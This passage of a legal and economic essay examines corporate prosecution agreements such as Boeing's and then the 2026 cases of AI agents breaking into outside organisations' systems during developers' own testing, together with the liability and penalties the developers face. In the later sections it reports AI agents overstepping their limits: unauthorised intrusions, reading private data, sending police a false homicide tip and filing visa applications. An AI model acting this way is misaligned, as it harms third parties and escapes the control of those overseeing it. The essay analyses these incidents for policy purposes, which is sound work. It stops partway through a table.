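A federal judge can refuse a plea agreement but has much less power to stop prosecutors from dropping a case. In May 2025 the Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) with Boeing and asked Judge O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Under the NPA, Boeing admits the crime but avoids a conviction. Instead of accepting a monitor, it chooses its own "independent compliance consultant", who reports to prosecutors. The terms last two years from when Boeing hires the consultant. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) observed that an NPA is the best result a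 company can get short of prosecutors not pursuing it at all, and is especially good for a company already charged.

Before the judge ruled, the department had made a binding promise not to pursue the charge even if he refused to dismiss it. Some families asked him to appoint a special prosecutor, and he declined.

O'Connor granted the dismissal in November 2025 but strongly criticised the agreement in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025). Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, as one had already acquitted a Boeing technical pilot. O'Connor called this argument "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession covering every element of the crime. The pilot's defence had been that he was a scapegoat for failures across the company, an argument unlikely to help the company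 itself. Boeing also could not easily contest the breach, because it had agreed that prosecutors alone would decide whether one had occurred.

He concluded that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to protect the flying public. But appeals court precedent allowed him to refuse only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, given no real reasons or ignored the victims' rights, and he found that they had done none of these. He had tried to get a more independent monitor in 2024, but Boeing ended up with no monitor.

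The families appealed and lost in March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so nothing was left to challenge. It found that prosecutors had conferred adequately with the families about the 2025 agreement and that the victims' rights law gave it no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. The families' lawyer objected in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. The court refused a rehearing in May, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, and its decision took effect in June.

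The new family fund could not pay anything until the dismissal was final. Ryan (2026) reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* that payments were about to begin in September 2026. Each victim's estate receives an equal share of about $1.28m.

### What the threat to prosecute was worth

Because of the breach, Boeing had to pay another $688.1m in penalties and compensation and spend at least $455m on its own programmes. Prosecutors therefore partly carried out the threat they had made in 2021.

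The financial threat to Boeing had been weak from the start. The government calculated the maximum fine for the offence at $487.2m, and Boeing had paid half of it in 2021. A conviction at trial could have added at most $243.6m, the amount Boeing then agreed to pay without being convicted. The families disputed the calculation. If it was right, prosecutors could otherwise threaten only the conviction itself, probation, a monitor and a public trial, all of which Boeing avoided.

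If a company in Boeing's position in 2021 could save $455m by leaving its factories out of its compliance programme, it would expect to gain by doing so as long as it put the chance of prosecutors declaring a breach below about 40%. This assumes that a breach would be settled on the 2025 terms, so the company would have to spend the $455m after all and pay another $688.1m. The $455m saving is only an illustration, because outsiders don't know what Boeing actually saved.

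The department argued that the agreement secured a fine, compensation and safety spending without the delay and uncertainty of a trial. It also pointed to Boeing's progress since the breach and to closer supervision by the FAA. Some families supported the deal. These are reasonable grounds for avoiding a trial, but they do not explain why Boeing no longer needed a monitor, which the department had insisted on a year earlier.

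Fear of a conviction's consequences had protected HSBC, but it is a poor explanation for Boeing's 2025 agreement. Prosecutors had asked for a guilty plea in 2024, and Boeing had agreed to give one, even though it is a large defence contractor and a conviction could have put its government business at risk. The reasons listed in the 2025 agreement do not include harm to the company, its workers or the economy. Between the plea deal and that agreement, a new administration took office with a more lenient policy on corporate crime.

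If Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement, prosecutors can bring the original charge again. But Boeing has now paid what they calculate to be the maximum fine. If a court credited those payments, as prosecutors did in 2025, Boeing would face no further fine for the MCAS fraud. Unless prosecutors also found a new crime, they could threaten Boeing only with a conviction and its consequences.

### Convictions and agreements since 2000

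Boeing's case is unusual because prosecutors declared a breach, so it is weak evidence of how such agreements normally work. Official statistics from the US Sentencing Commission count only organizations that courts have convicted and sentenced. They leave out deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements, so outside researchers have to collect those. Law professor Brandon Garrett's Corporate Prosecution Registry gathers the documents case by case.

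Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants prosecutors to stop using these agreements, has combined the Commission's figures with its own count of DPAs and NPAs. The table adds up the yearly figures from *Federal Data Shows Steep DOJ Enforcement Drop in Fiscal Year 2024* (Claypool, 2025) over four-year periods.

| Fiscal years | Organizations convicted | DPAs and NPAs | Agreements as share of total |
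|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | 820 | 14 | 2% |
| 2005–2008 | 800 | 102 | 11% |
| 2009–2012 | 673 | 133 | 17% |
| 2013–2016 | 647 | 182 | 22% |
| 2017–2020 | 442 | 137 | 24% |
| 2021–2024 | 382 | 74 | 16% |

Convictions peaked at 304 in 2000, when there were only two agreements, and fell to 80 in 2024. Public Citizen calls the convictions "prosecutions" and attributes them to the president then in office. But the Commission counts a case when the court sentences the defendant, often years after the investigation began, so some cases began under an earlier administration.

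A shift from convictions to agreements can explain only part of the decline in convictions. Between the first period and 2017–2020, convictions fell by 378 while agreements rose by 123. Even if every additional agreement replaced a conviction, agreements would account for about a third of the fall. Both declined after 2020.

The agreements matter more than their number suggests because they go mostly to large companies. About 70% of the 4,946 organizations convicted between 1992 and 2021 had fewer than 50 employees, and about 6% had 1,000 or more. By contrast, 10 of the 14 companies that received agreements in 2023 had at least 5,000 employees, according to Public Citizen figures published by Common Dreams (2024). Large companies' share of convictions has also begun to rise. Organizations with 1,000 or more employees made up 19% of those convicted in fiscal 2025, although that was only about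 21 companies.

### Fines, individuals and repeat offenders

The average fine on an organization in fiscal 2025 was $38.3m, but the median was only $500,000, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*. Six money-laundering cases produced more than half of the $3bn in total fines. The Commission also reports that courts reduced the fine in 23 of the 110 cases because the organization could not afford the full amount. Organizations that cannot pay their full fines are therefore common in criminal courts, though most are much smaller than HSBC and Boeing.

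Prosecutors also indicted at least one related individual in 62% of the fiscal 2025 cases, compared with the roughly one-third that Werle cited for corporate settlements from 2001 to 2014. But the two groups of companies are very different. Most convicted organizations are small private firms, where the owner may have committed the crime personally. Owners made up 23% of the individuals charged and board members 13%, while more than half were not high-level officials. In a company the size of Boeing, many people may each know only part of what happened, and those at the top can say that nobody told them.

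Public Citizen finds that 15% of the agreements between the Justice Department and large corporations involve repeat offenders. HSBC and Boeing each received a second agreement. The Sentencing Commission reports that 8% of the organizations convicted in fiscal 2025 had a history of misconduct, counting civil cases and pending charges as well as convictions. These figures are too different to show whether companies reoffend more often after deferred prosecution agreements than after convictions. A bank with 200,000 employees has many more chances to reoffend than a garage with ten, and the Commission's figure describes companies before their latest conviction, not what they did after it.

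### Policy in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the department announced that it would generally avoid giving the same company successive DPAs or NPAs. Since then, every settlement with criminal penalties and forfeiture of $1bn or more has included a guilty plea, according to Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026). Between 2009 and 2020, six DPAs and NPAs carried criminal penalties that large. Large companies do sometimes plead guilty, as Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas did.

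In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the department's Criminal Division promised not to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and corrects the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Previously such a company had only a presumption against prosecution. The division also told prosecutors to impose a monitor only when a company could not be expected to reform without one, and the department ended several existing monitorships early.

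The department has since adopted a policy for all its corporate criminal cases. In July 2026 an optometry practice became the first healthcare company to avoid charges under it, according to Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy*. In an October memo, the department told prosecutors to give great weight to whether a fraud involved government programmes, national security or immigration offences, according to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*. The department's new Fraud Division must also follow the general policy on companies, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*.

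Two law firms that defend companies in these investigations published very different enforcement totals for 2025, so the size of that year's decline depends on which count is used.

| Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gibson Dunn | 74 | 8 DPAs, 6 NPAs, and 60 guilty pleas and public decisions not to prosecute |
| Paul, Weiss | 34 | 21 guilty pleas, 5 decisions not to prosecute, 5 NPAs and 3 DPAs |
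| U.S. Sentencing Commission | 110 | Organizations sentenced in the year to September 2025, after a plea or trial |

Most of the difference between the firms must come from guilty pleas, since neither found many DPAs or NPAs. Local federal prosecutors took part in 85% of Gibson Dunn's cases, and more than a third of the pleas it has recorded since 2022 involved environmental authorities. A search focused on headquarters and major fraud cases would miss many of these. Paul, Weiss says only that its total comes from a review of public records. The Commission's figure is higher than either firm's because it includes small companies whose cases attracted no publicity.

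Paul, Weiss saw a slowdown in 2025. Gibson Dunn thought the year did not depart dramatically from earlier ones, although its total had fallen from 104 in 2024 and the money recovered had roughly halved to $4.4bn. The Commission's count rose from 80 to 110. These figures can all be right, because many of the companies sentenced in 2025 had settled or faced charges before the change of administration. *2025 DOJ Fraud Section Year in Review* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the Fraud Section's corporate settlements and charges against individuals were in line with 2024.

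These totals exclude cases that the government abandons. By January 2026 the administration had cancelled at least 162 corporate enforcement actions and halted 14 more, so at least 18 companies avoided $3.1bn in penalties. Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026) took these numbers from Public Citizen, which it describes as a progressive advocacy group. By October the count had reached 205 corporations, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants*. Not all of these cases are criminal, because the group's earlier lists included civil lawsuits over issues such as pollution and job discrimination.

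Officials have signalled that they would rather prosecute employees than companies. But they have also dropped charges against some individuals, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Common Dreams. If prosecutors spare a company because they intend to charge the employees responsible, and then spare those employees too, they deter neither.

### The case for leniency

The law professor Jennifer Arlen developed the main economic argument for treating cooperative companies leniently. A company is often best placed to detect its own employees' crimes, but punishing it whenever the authorities learn of a crime can discourage it from looking.

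Suppose a company's staff commit a fraud in 20% of years and the authorities discover 20% of these frauds. If the fine is $500m, the company expects to pay $20m a year. Internal audits would halve the number of frauds but leave a trail of evidence, so the authorities would discover 60% of those that remained. The expected fine would rise to $30m a year (10% × 60% × $500m), so the company is better off without audits, even if they are free.

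Now suppose a company that reports its own fraud pays only $100m. If it audits, it finds every fraud and reports it, because hiding one would cost $300m on average. It then expects to pay $10m a year, half what it would pay without audits. Leniency therefore gives the company a reason to look for fraud, and less fraud occurs as a result.

The same reasoning supports DPAs that reward companies for handing over evidence against individuals. It can also justify requiring internal reforms, though Arlen argues that prosecutors should impose them only where managers personally stand to gain from weak policing. Boeing seems to fit that description. If executives are under pressure to deliver planes, they have reason not to look too closely at how workers build them. An outside monitor is most useful in such a company.

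Leniency works in the example only because a company that keeps quiet still faces the $500m fine. If managers believe the company will never pay more than $100m, the expected fine is $4m without audits and $6m with them, so they again choose not to audit. Prosecutors who settle cheaply with companies that did not report, or that broke an earlier agreement, reduce the reward for reporting. Boeing's second agreement may therefore have affected how other companies value reporting.

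### Paying for permission

Public Citizen argues that prosecutors should offer companies a choice between a guilty plea and a trial. It says deferred prosecution agreements reassure companies that push the limits of the law, because they can expect to pay and carry on. It also warns that companies may tolerate crimes and then claim to discover them when they are about to be exposed.

In the example, reporting costs $100m and concealment costs $500m if the authorities find out, so reporting is cheaper only when the chance of discovery is above 20%. A company would still hide the frauds least likely to be discovered, and some of the reports that prosecutors reward will concern crimes they would have found anyway.

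In August 2025 prosecutors declined to charge the insurer Liberty Mutual after it reported bribery by its Indian subsidiary. The subsidiary had paid almost $1.5m to officials at state-owned banks and made nearly $5m in profit. Liberty Mutual surrendered about $4.7m and dismissed or otherwise parted with the staff involved. A company that expects such leniency for reporting itself roughly breaks even on the crimes it reports and keeps the profit from any that nobody discovers. Surrendering the profit does not by itself deter it, so deterrence depends on what happens to its employees and on the cost of investigating and reforming.

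A company can also report a crime and keep committing it. Millicom, a telecommunications group, told the department in 2015 about possible bribery at its Guatemalan subsidiary, TIGO. Prosecutors closed their investigation in 2018. They reopened it only because new evidence emerged in 2020, and they found that the bribes had continued after the report. For that reason, and because some of the bribe money came from drug trafficking, they gave TIGO a DPA in November 2025 instead of letting it off.

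Critics often say that settlements have become a cost of doing business. Under Becker's rule, that is a problem only if the settlements are too small. But the criticism also applies to crimes that are meant to be forbidden outright, no matter how much a company would pay to commit them. Deceiving a safety regulator is probably one of them, because the regulator cannot protect the public if companies can buy the right to mislead it.

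### Why the record cannot settle the argument

To tell whether DPAs deter crime, researchers would need to know how much crime companies commit, but the records cover only the crimes that come to light. A hundred cases could result from 1,000 crimes with a 10% chance of detection or 500 with a 20% chance. The fall in convictions since 2000 could mean that companies behave better, hide crimes better or face less determined prosecutors. Counts of repeat offenders have the same problem, because a company under a DPA must report new evidence of wrongdoing and may have a monitor. The authorities may therefore catch more of its later crimes even if it commits fewer.

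Comparing companies that received agreements with companies that courts convicted does not solve this, because prosecutors choose which companies get agreements. In fiscal 2025 courts used the standard fine formula for 36 organizations. None of them had reported its own offence, and only one had an effective compliance programme. Companies that report their offences and have effective programmes are more likely to receive an agreement or avoid charges. If they later commit fewer crimes, that may be because they were already less likely to offend. The comparison can also be biased in the other direction, since prosecutors tend to give agreements to very large companies, which have more opportunities to offend again.

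The most important effect would be on companies that prosecutors never investigate. They all hear about the same settlements, so there are no companies outside the policy to compare them with. Policy changes usually come with a new administration, which may also move investigators to other work, as happened in 2025.

A change that reached some companies before others, as the Texas bond rule did, would be more informative. For example, local federal prosecutors' offices could adopt a new policy on DPAs at different times, in random order. Researchers would still need a measure of crime that did not depend on those prosecutors, such as random audits of Medicare bills or aircraft build records.

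## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the sanctions available

In 2026 four AI developers reported that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers, had broken into other organisations' systems during the developers' own training and testing. No employee had ordered the break-ins, whereas at HSBC and Boeing prosecutors could point to employees who had broken the law. By early December the developers faced subpoenas, a lawsuit and a likely European investigation, but no authority had announced a fine or a criminal charge.

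### Who was affected and who disclosed it

On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The hacking took place between July 9 and July 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models were responsible and called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident".

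Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own test records. It published the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and more disclosures followed.

| Made public | Developer | Whose systems the agents entered | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | July |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Three unnamed organisations | From April |
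| By September 18 | Meta | One unnamed company | Not stated |
| September 9 | Anthropic | One unnamed third party | January |
| September 18 | Google | Three unnamed companies | May |
| September 23 | OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal and two state agencies | June |
| October 2 | OpenAI | New South Wales parks service | June |

*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, an Associated Press report (Tucker, 2026), covered Meta's disclosure along with the others. In the January case, described in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026), the model read one person's private information. In the most serious of Anthropic's other three incidents, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. OpenAI said its models had seen aggregate health statistics and file names in the Medicare portal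 but no patient records (*OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, ABC News, 2026).

The developers also disclosed misuse that involved no break-in. Agents apparently belonging to OpenAI posted about 18,000 messages to one another on a small German wiki. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department, which processed none of them.

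Hugging Face caught the intruders itself, but most of the other victims seem to have learned of the break-ins from the developers. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24 and began notifying the victims three days later. The first two it reached had not noticed anything.

OpenAI was slower to report the intrusions in Australia. It learned of them in mid-August but did not notify the Medicare agency until September 10. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the only notice was an email to a general government inbox (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI replied that it had wanted to give a full account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

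Google confirmed its incidents only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Irregular, the outside company that ran the test, said that in late July it had told the developers involved. Google said it had contacted the affected companies.

If victims rarely notice a break-in, the chance of a sanction depends largely on whether developers search their own records and report what they find. Arlen's argument for leniency towards companies that report themselves therefore applies here too. Even a willing developer can miss a break-in. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, overlooked the January case.

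### Why criminal charges are difficult

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody is known to have told the agents to attack real organisations, and Anthropic had told its models that their environment was a simulation.

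The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment containing a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". Charging OpenAI is difficult because courts can attribute an employee's intent to the company but have no such rule for software. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

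Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a charge under the current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, disagreed, saying that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do, and that any repetition would be "knowing".

That argument is stronger for future incidents than for those already disclosed. All the break-ins with known dates seem to have happened before OpenAI's July disclosure, although Anthropic's model submitted 19 of its 20 visa applications in August. Knowing that an agent might break in somewhere is also closer to recklessness than to knowledge of a particular intrusion. The Act punishes reckless damage, but only when the intruder accessed the computer intentionally.

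Prosecutors can also prove knowledge through the doctrine of willful blindness. As Just Security explains, a court can treat defendants as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided learning it. A developer that stopped checking its agents' activity after July would be more exposed to this argument than one that searched its records thoroughly.

### The Justice Department's December guidance

On December 3 Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memo on how prosecutors should assess compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Under the memo, a company can be criminally liable for a task it delegated to AI, but unexpected behavior by the AI is not enough by itself, according to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*. Prosecutors still have to prove the state of mind that the offence requires.

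Blanche also told prosecutors that a company's deficient controls do not prove a crime under most laws. A footnote gives the Bank Secrecy Act as an exception. HSBC faced charges under that law for its weak controls against money laundering, and prosecutors did not have to show that anyone at the bank meant to help drug traffickers. No similar federal offence covers a developer that fails to contain its agents.

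The memo may matter more as a guide to evidence. Prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its staff and its AI did, and whether it was reasonable to use an AI service that stores no prompts or outputs. Instructing an AI system to follow the law is not enough to show that a company's controls work.

A company can earn credit for a sound programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct, particularly if the programme detected the problem in time for the company to fix and report it. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) notes that the department disclaimed any role as a "general regulator" of AI and said the memo created no new legal obligations. The guidance therefore mainly affects how prosecutors treat a company once they have an offence to charge. It does little about accidental break-ins, because prosecutors may have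 no offence to charge in those cases.

### Negligence claims

A victim suing for negligence has to prove carelessness that caused a loss, but not intent. Each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee, which helps later plaintiffs. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that companies using advanced agents will increasingly have to take reasonable precautions against such attacks. Anthropic has listed measures that could have prevented its incidents, including live monitoring of the tests. That list could help a plaintiff argue that the company had been careless.

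But courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer using its model (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The customer's share is not an issue in these break-ins, because the developers ran or commissioned the tests. In some cases, though, they could try to shift part of the blame to Irregular. Anthropic attributed its first three incidents to a misunderstanding with the firm, but said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

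Victims would also find it hard to bring large claims for the known losses. Many US courts limit negligence damages for purely financial harm, which could exclude much of what a victim spends investigating an intrusion.

By September 30, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). ABC News identified the plaintiff as an AI safety group suing over the Hugging Face attack. A group whose systems the agents did not enter may struggle to show a loss. Hugging Face has a more obvious claim, but it worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for collaborating.

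OpenAI offered Australia help without a court order. It promised money for cyber defences and for a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it would work with the government on how developers should disclose such incidents. A voluntary payment can help repair the harm, but a developer that expects to choose the amount has less reason to prevent another incident.

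### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving intent. Some experts told Johnson that it could treat hacking by AI agents as such a practice and fine the developers. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation unless the company has broken a specific rule. It usually has to obtain an order first, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook's $5bn penalty in 2019, for example, was for violating a 2012 order.

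An unfair practice must also cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. That may be hard to show when the victims are technology companies and Australian agencies. A deception case would depend instead on what a developer promised about its safeguards.

In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

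### The EU's AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. Negligence is enough for a fine, so the Commission does not have to prove intent, which American prosecutors must do.

The Act exempts research and testing on a model before its release, and some lawyers argue that this covers the break-ins, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test met that description once the agent reached a real company, although the developers would reply that they never meant to test it there. The exemption is also a weaker defence for any model that was already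 on the market. The developers could also contest fines on the ground that most of the known break-ins happened before the Commission's power to fine began.

On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

### The White House accord and the October warning

On September 29 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that include strict internal controls to keep AI working as planned and to detect and fix problems quickly. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

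Ten days after the signing, the administration took a harsher tone. Anthropic had just told officials about the visa applications, and leaders of the White House's AI task force responded that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". The statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

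An auditor may find problems that a developer would miss or prefer not to report, but neither the accord nor the warning sets a penalty. The FTC, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the task force, might bring a deception claim against a developer that publicly promised safeguards and then neglected them. That would give a voluntary promise some legal force, but only if the agency chose to act.

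### Maximum penalties and company revenue

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report certain incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Both laws set fixed limits on penalties.

The table compares the limits with the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, which took in slightly more than $400bn in 2025.

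| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of Alphabet's revenue | Time Alphabet takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, about $12bn | 3% | 11 days |
| SB 53 | $1m per violation | 0.00025% | 79 seconds |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1m | 0.00025% | 79 seconds |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3m | 0.00075% | 4 minutes |

The European maximum is about 12,000 times California's. That ratio alone does not show that California's limit is too low, because Becker's rule does not depend on revenue. If the authorities detect one violation in five, a $1m penalty is large enough for violations that do up to $200,000 of harm. Failing to report a minor incident might do less harm than that, but hiding evidence that a model could cause a disaster would do more.

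California's SB 53 also probably did not require developers to report most of the 2026 break-ins. Loss of control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and none of the break-ins is known to have hurt anyone. The law has other grounds for reporting, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

With the same one-in-five chance of detection, the maximum European fine for Alphabet would be large enough to deter violations that do up to $2.4bn of harm. For a developer with turnover below €500m, the maximum is €15m, which would deter only violations that do up to €3m of harm. Tying the limit to turnover protects a small company from ruin, but a small company with a capable model may be able to do as much damage as a large one.

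### Why the developers have not faced penalties

The evidence that the law does not fit is strongest for criminal charges. Two former Justice Department officials, Bailey and Raj, doubted that the hacking law fits, and Blanche's memo confirmed that prosecutors would still have to prove intent or another guilty state of mind where the offence requires it. But Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the department has laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds gaps in liability, especially for the companies that develop the models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties have called for new civil and criminal liability, which suggests that they doubt existing law is enough. Gaps in the law do not explain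 why European regulators, who can fine a company for negligence, have imposed no penalties.

The short time elapsed may explain much of that absence. By early December, less than five months had passed since OpenAI's first disclosure, and the Commission had held its power to fine for only four months. Prosecutors took about 22 months after the second 737 MAX crash to charge Boeing. The FTC's subpoenas and the Commission's plans are what one would expect if the authorities were still gathering evidence.

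Some evidence also suggests reluctance to prosecute. The Department of Justice's January memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) quotes the president's policy that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", though the task force was concerned with state regulation, not crimes by developers. In September FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who created rogue models intending to commit a crime. This would exclude all four developers, but Patel may only have been describing what the law allows.

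Other officials have taken a harder line. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed the exemption from liability that he said AI developers were asking for. He and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, and President Trump said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand. In November the department set up a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). These statements and the task force don't show that prosecutors will bring a case, but they suggest that the government has not settled on protecting the developers.

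The developers say the break-ins were accidents that they found, disclosed and are fixing. OpenAI said it had tightened controls even though this slowed its research. Anthropic called its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the model's aims. It also stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. These replies are a reasonable defence against a charge of intentional hacking, but they are less persuasive against a claim of negligence, which concerns whether the developers should have had such controls before the tests began.

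No official is known to have said that prosecuting an AI developer would endanger the economy, as British officials warned about HSBC. But the HSBC emails became public only in 2016, more than three years after the settlement, so officials could be giving similar warnings now in private. Actions by the FTC and the European Commission will be more informative than the lack of criminal charges, because neither has to prove intent. If they found serious carelessness and still closed their cases without a penalty or a binding order, reluctance would become the more likely explanation.

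## Whether AI developers could pay, and damages for near misses

Any of the four developers could pay for the known losses from the 2026 break-ins, but the losses from a worse accident might be more than they could pay. How well liability can prevent such an accident depends partly on how much money developers have and how much of it a court could reach.

### A $20bn test

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) asked which frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could absorb a $20bn judgment. Trout chose $20bn because it is roughly the most liability insurance a company can buy. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear plants, cover a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several. The test therefore measures how much insurance could add to what developers can already pay. It doesn't measure whether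 they could pay for the worst harm their models might do.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. He had earlier treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem, and he was surprised to conclude that other problems mattered more. This conclusion does not obviously favor his employer, since it weakens the usual argument for compulsory insurance, which he still supports for other reasons.

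Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily have paid a $20bn judgment, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere could not have paid it. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $2bn a year, so it would probably have needed new money from investors to survive. OpenAI had revenue of $3.7bn in 2024 and lost an estimated $5bn. Trout could not tell whether its investors would put in more money or pull out.

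He thought xAI was safer, partly because it controlled a large supercomputer and partly because its backer, Elon Musk, was the world's richest man. The second reason is weak, since a court could not have made Musk pay merely because he owned the company. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

Trout's figures for Anthropic are now far out of date. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0bn in the third quarter of 2026 alone and an operating loss of $567m, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At the end of June, only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's holdings at $131bn.

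In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81bn, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Existing shareholders keep the proceeds of any shares they sell, but they planned to sell only 3% of the shares offered, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began. If the final split was similar, Anthropic received about $79bn before fees. Allowing for some spending since June, it would then have roughly $200bn, and a $20bn judgment would take about a tenth of that.

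Anthropic also reported a net loss of almost $81bn for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's share price rose, and that investors have in effect already converted those notes into shares. The company has committed $895.4bn to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is the larger claim on its future income.

OpenAI's position is less secure. It lost $21bn on revenue of $13.07bn in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Its latest quarterly operating loss was $13.5bn, according to a *Financial Times* figure quoted in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI is on track to use up another $40bn in cash in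 2027.

OpenAI is still private, so outsiders know less about its cash and debts. It is reportedly trying to raise up to $20bn at a valuation of $1.25tn, a figure that EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) describes as unverified. A $20bn judgment would use up all of that money, which is more than five months of this year's cash burn.

| Developer | Trout's answer in 2025 | Finances in late 2026 | Could it pay $20bn now? |
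|---|---|---|---|
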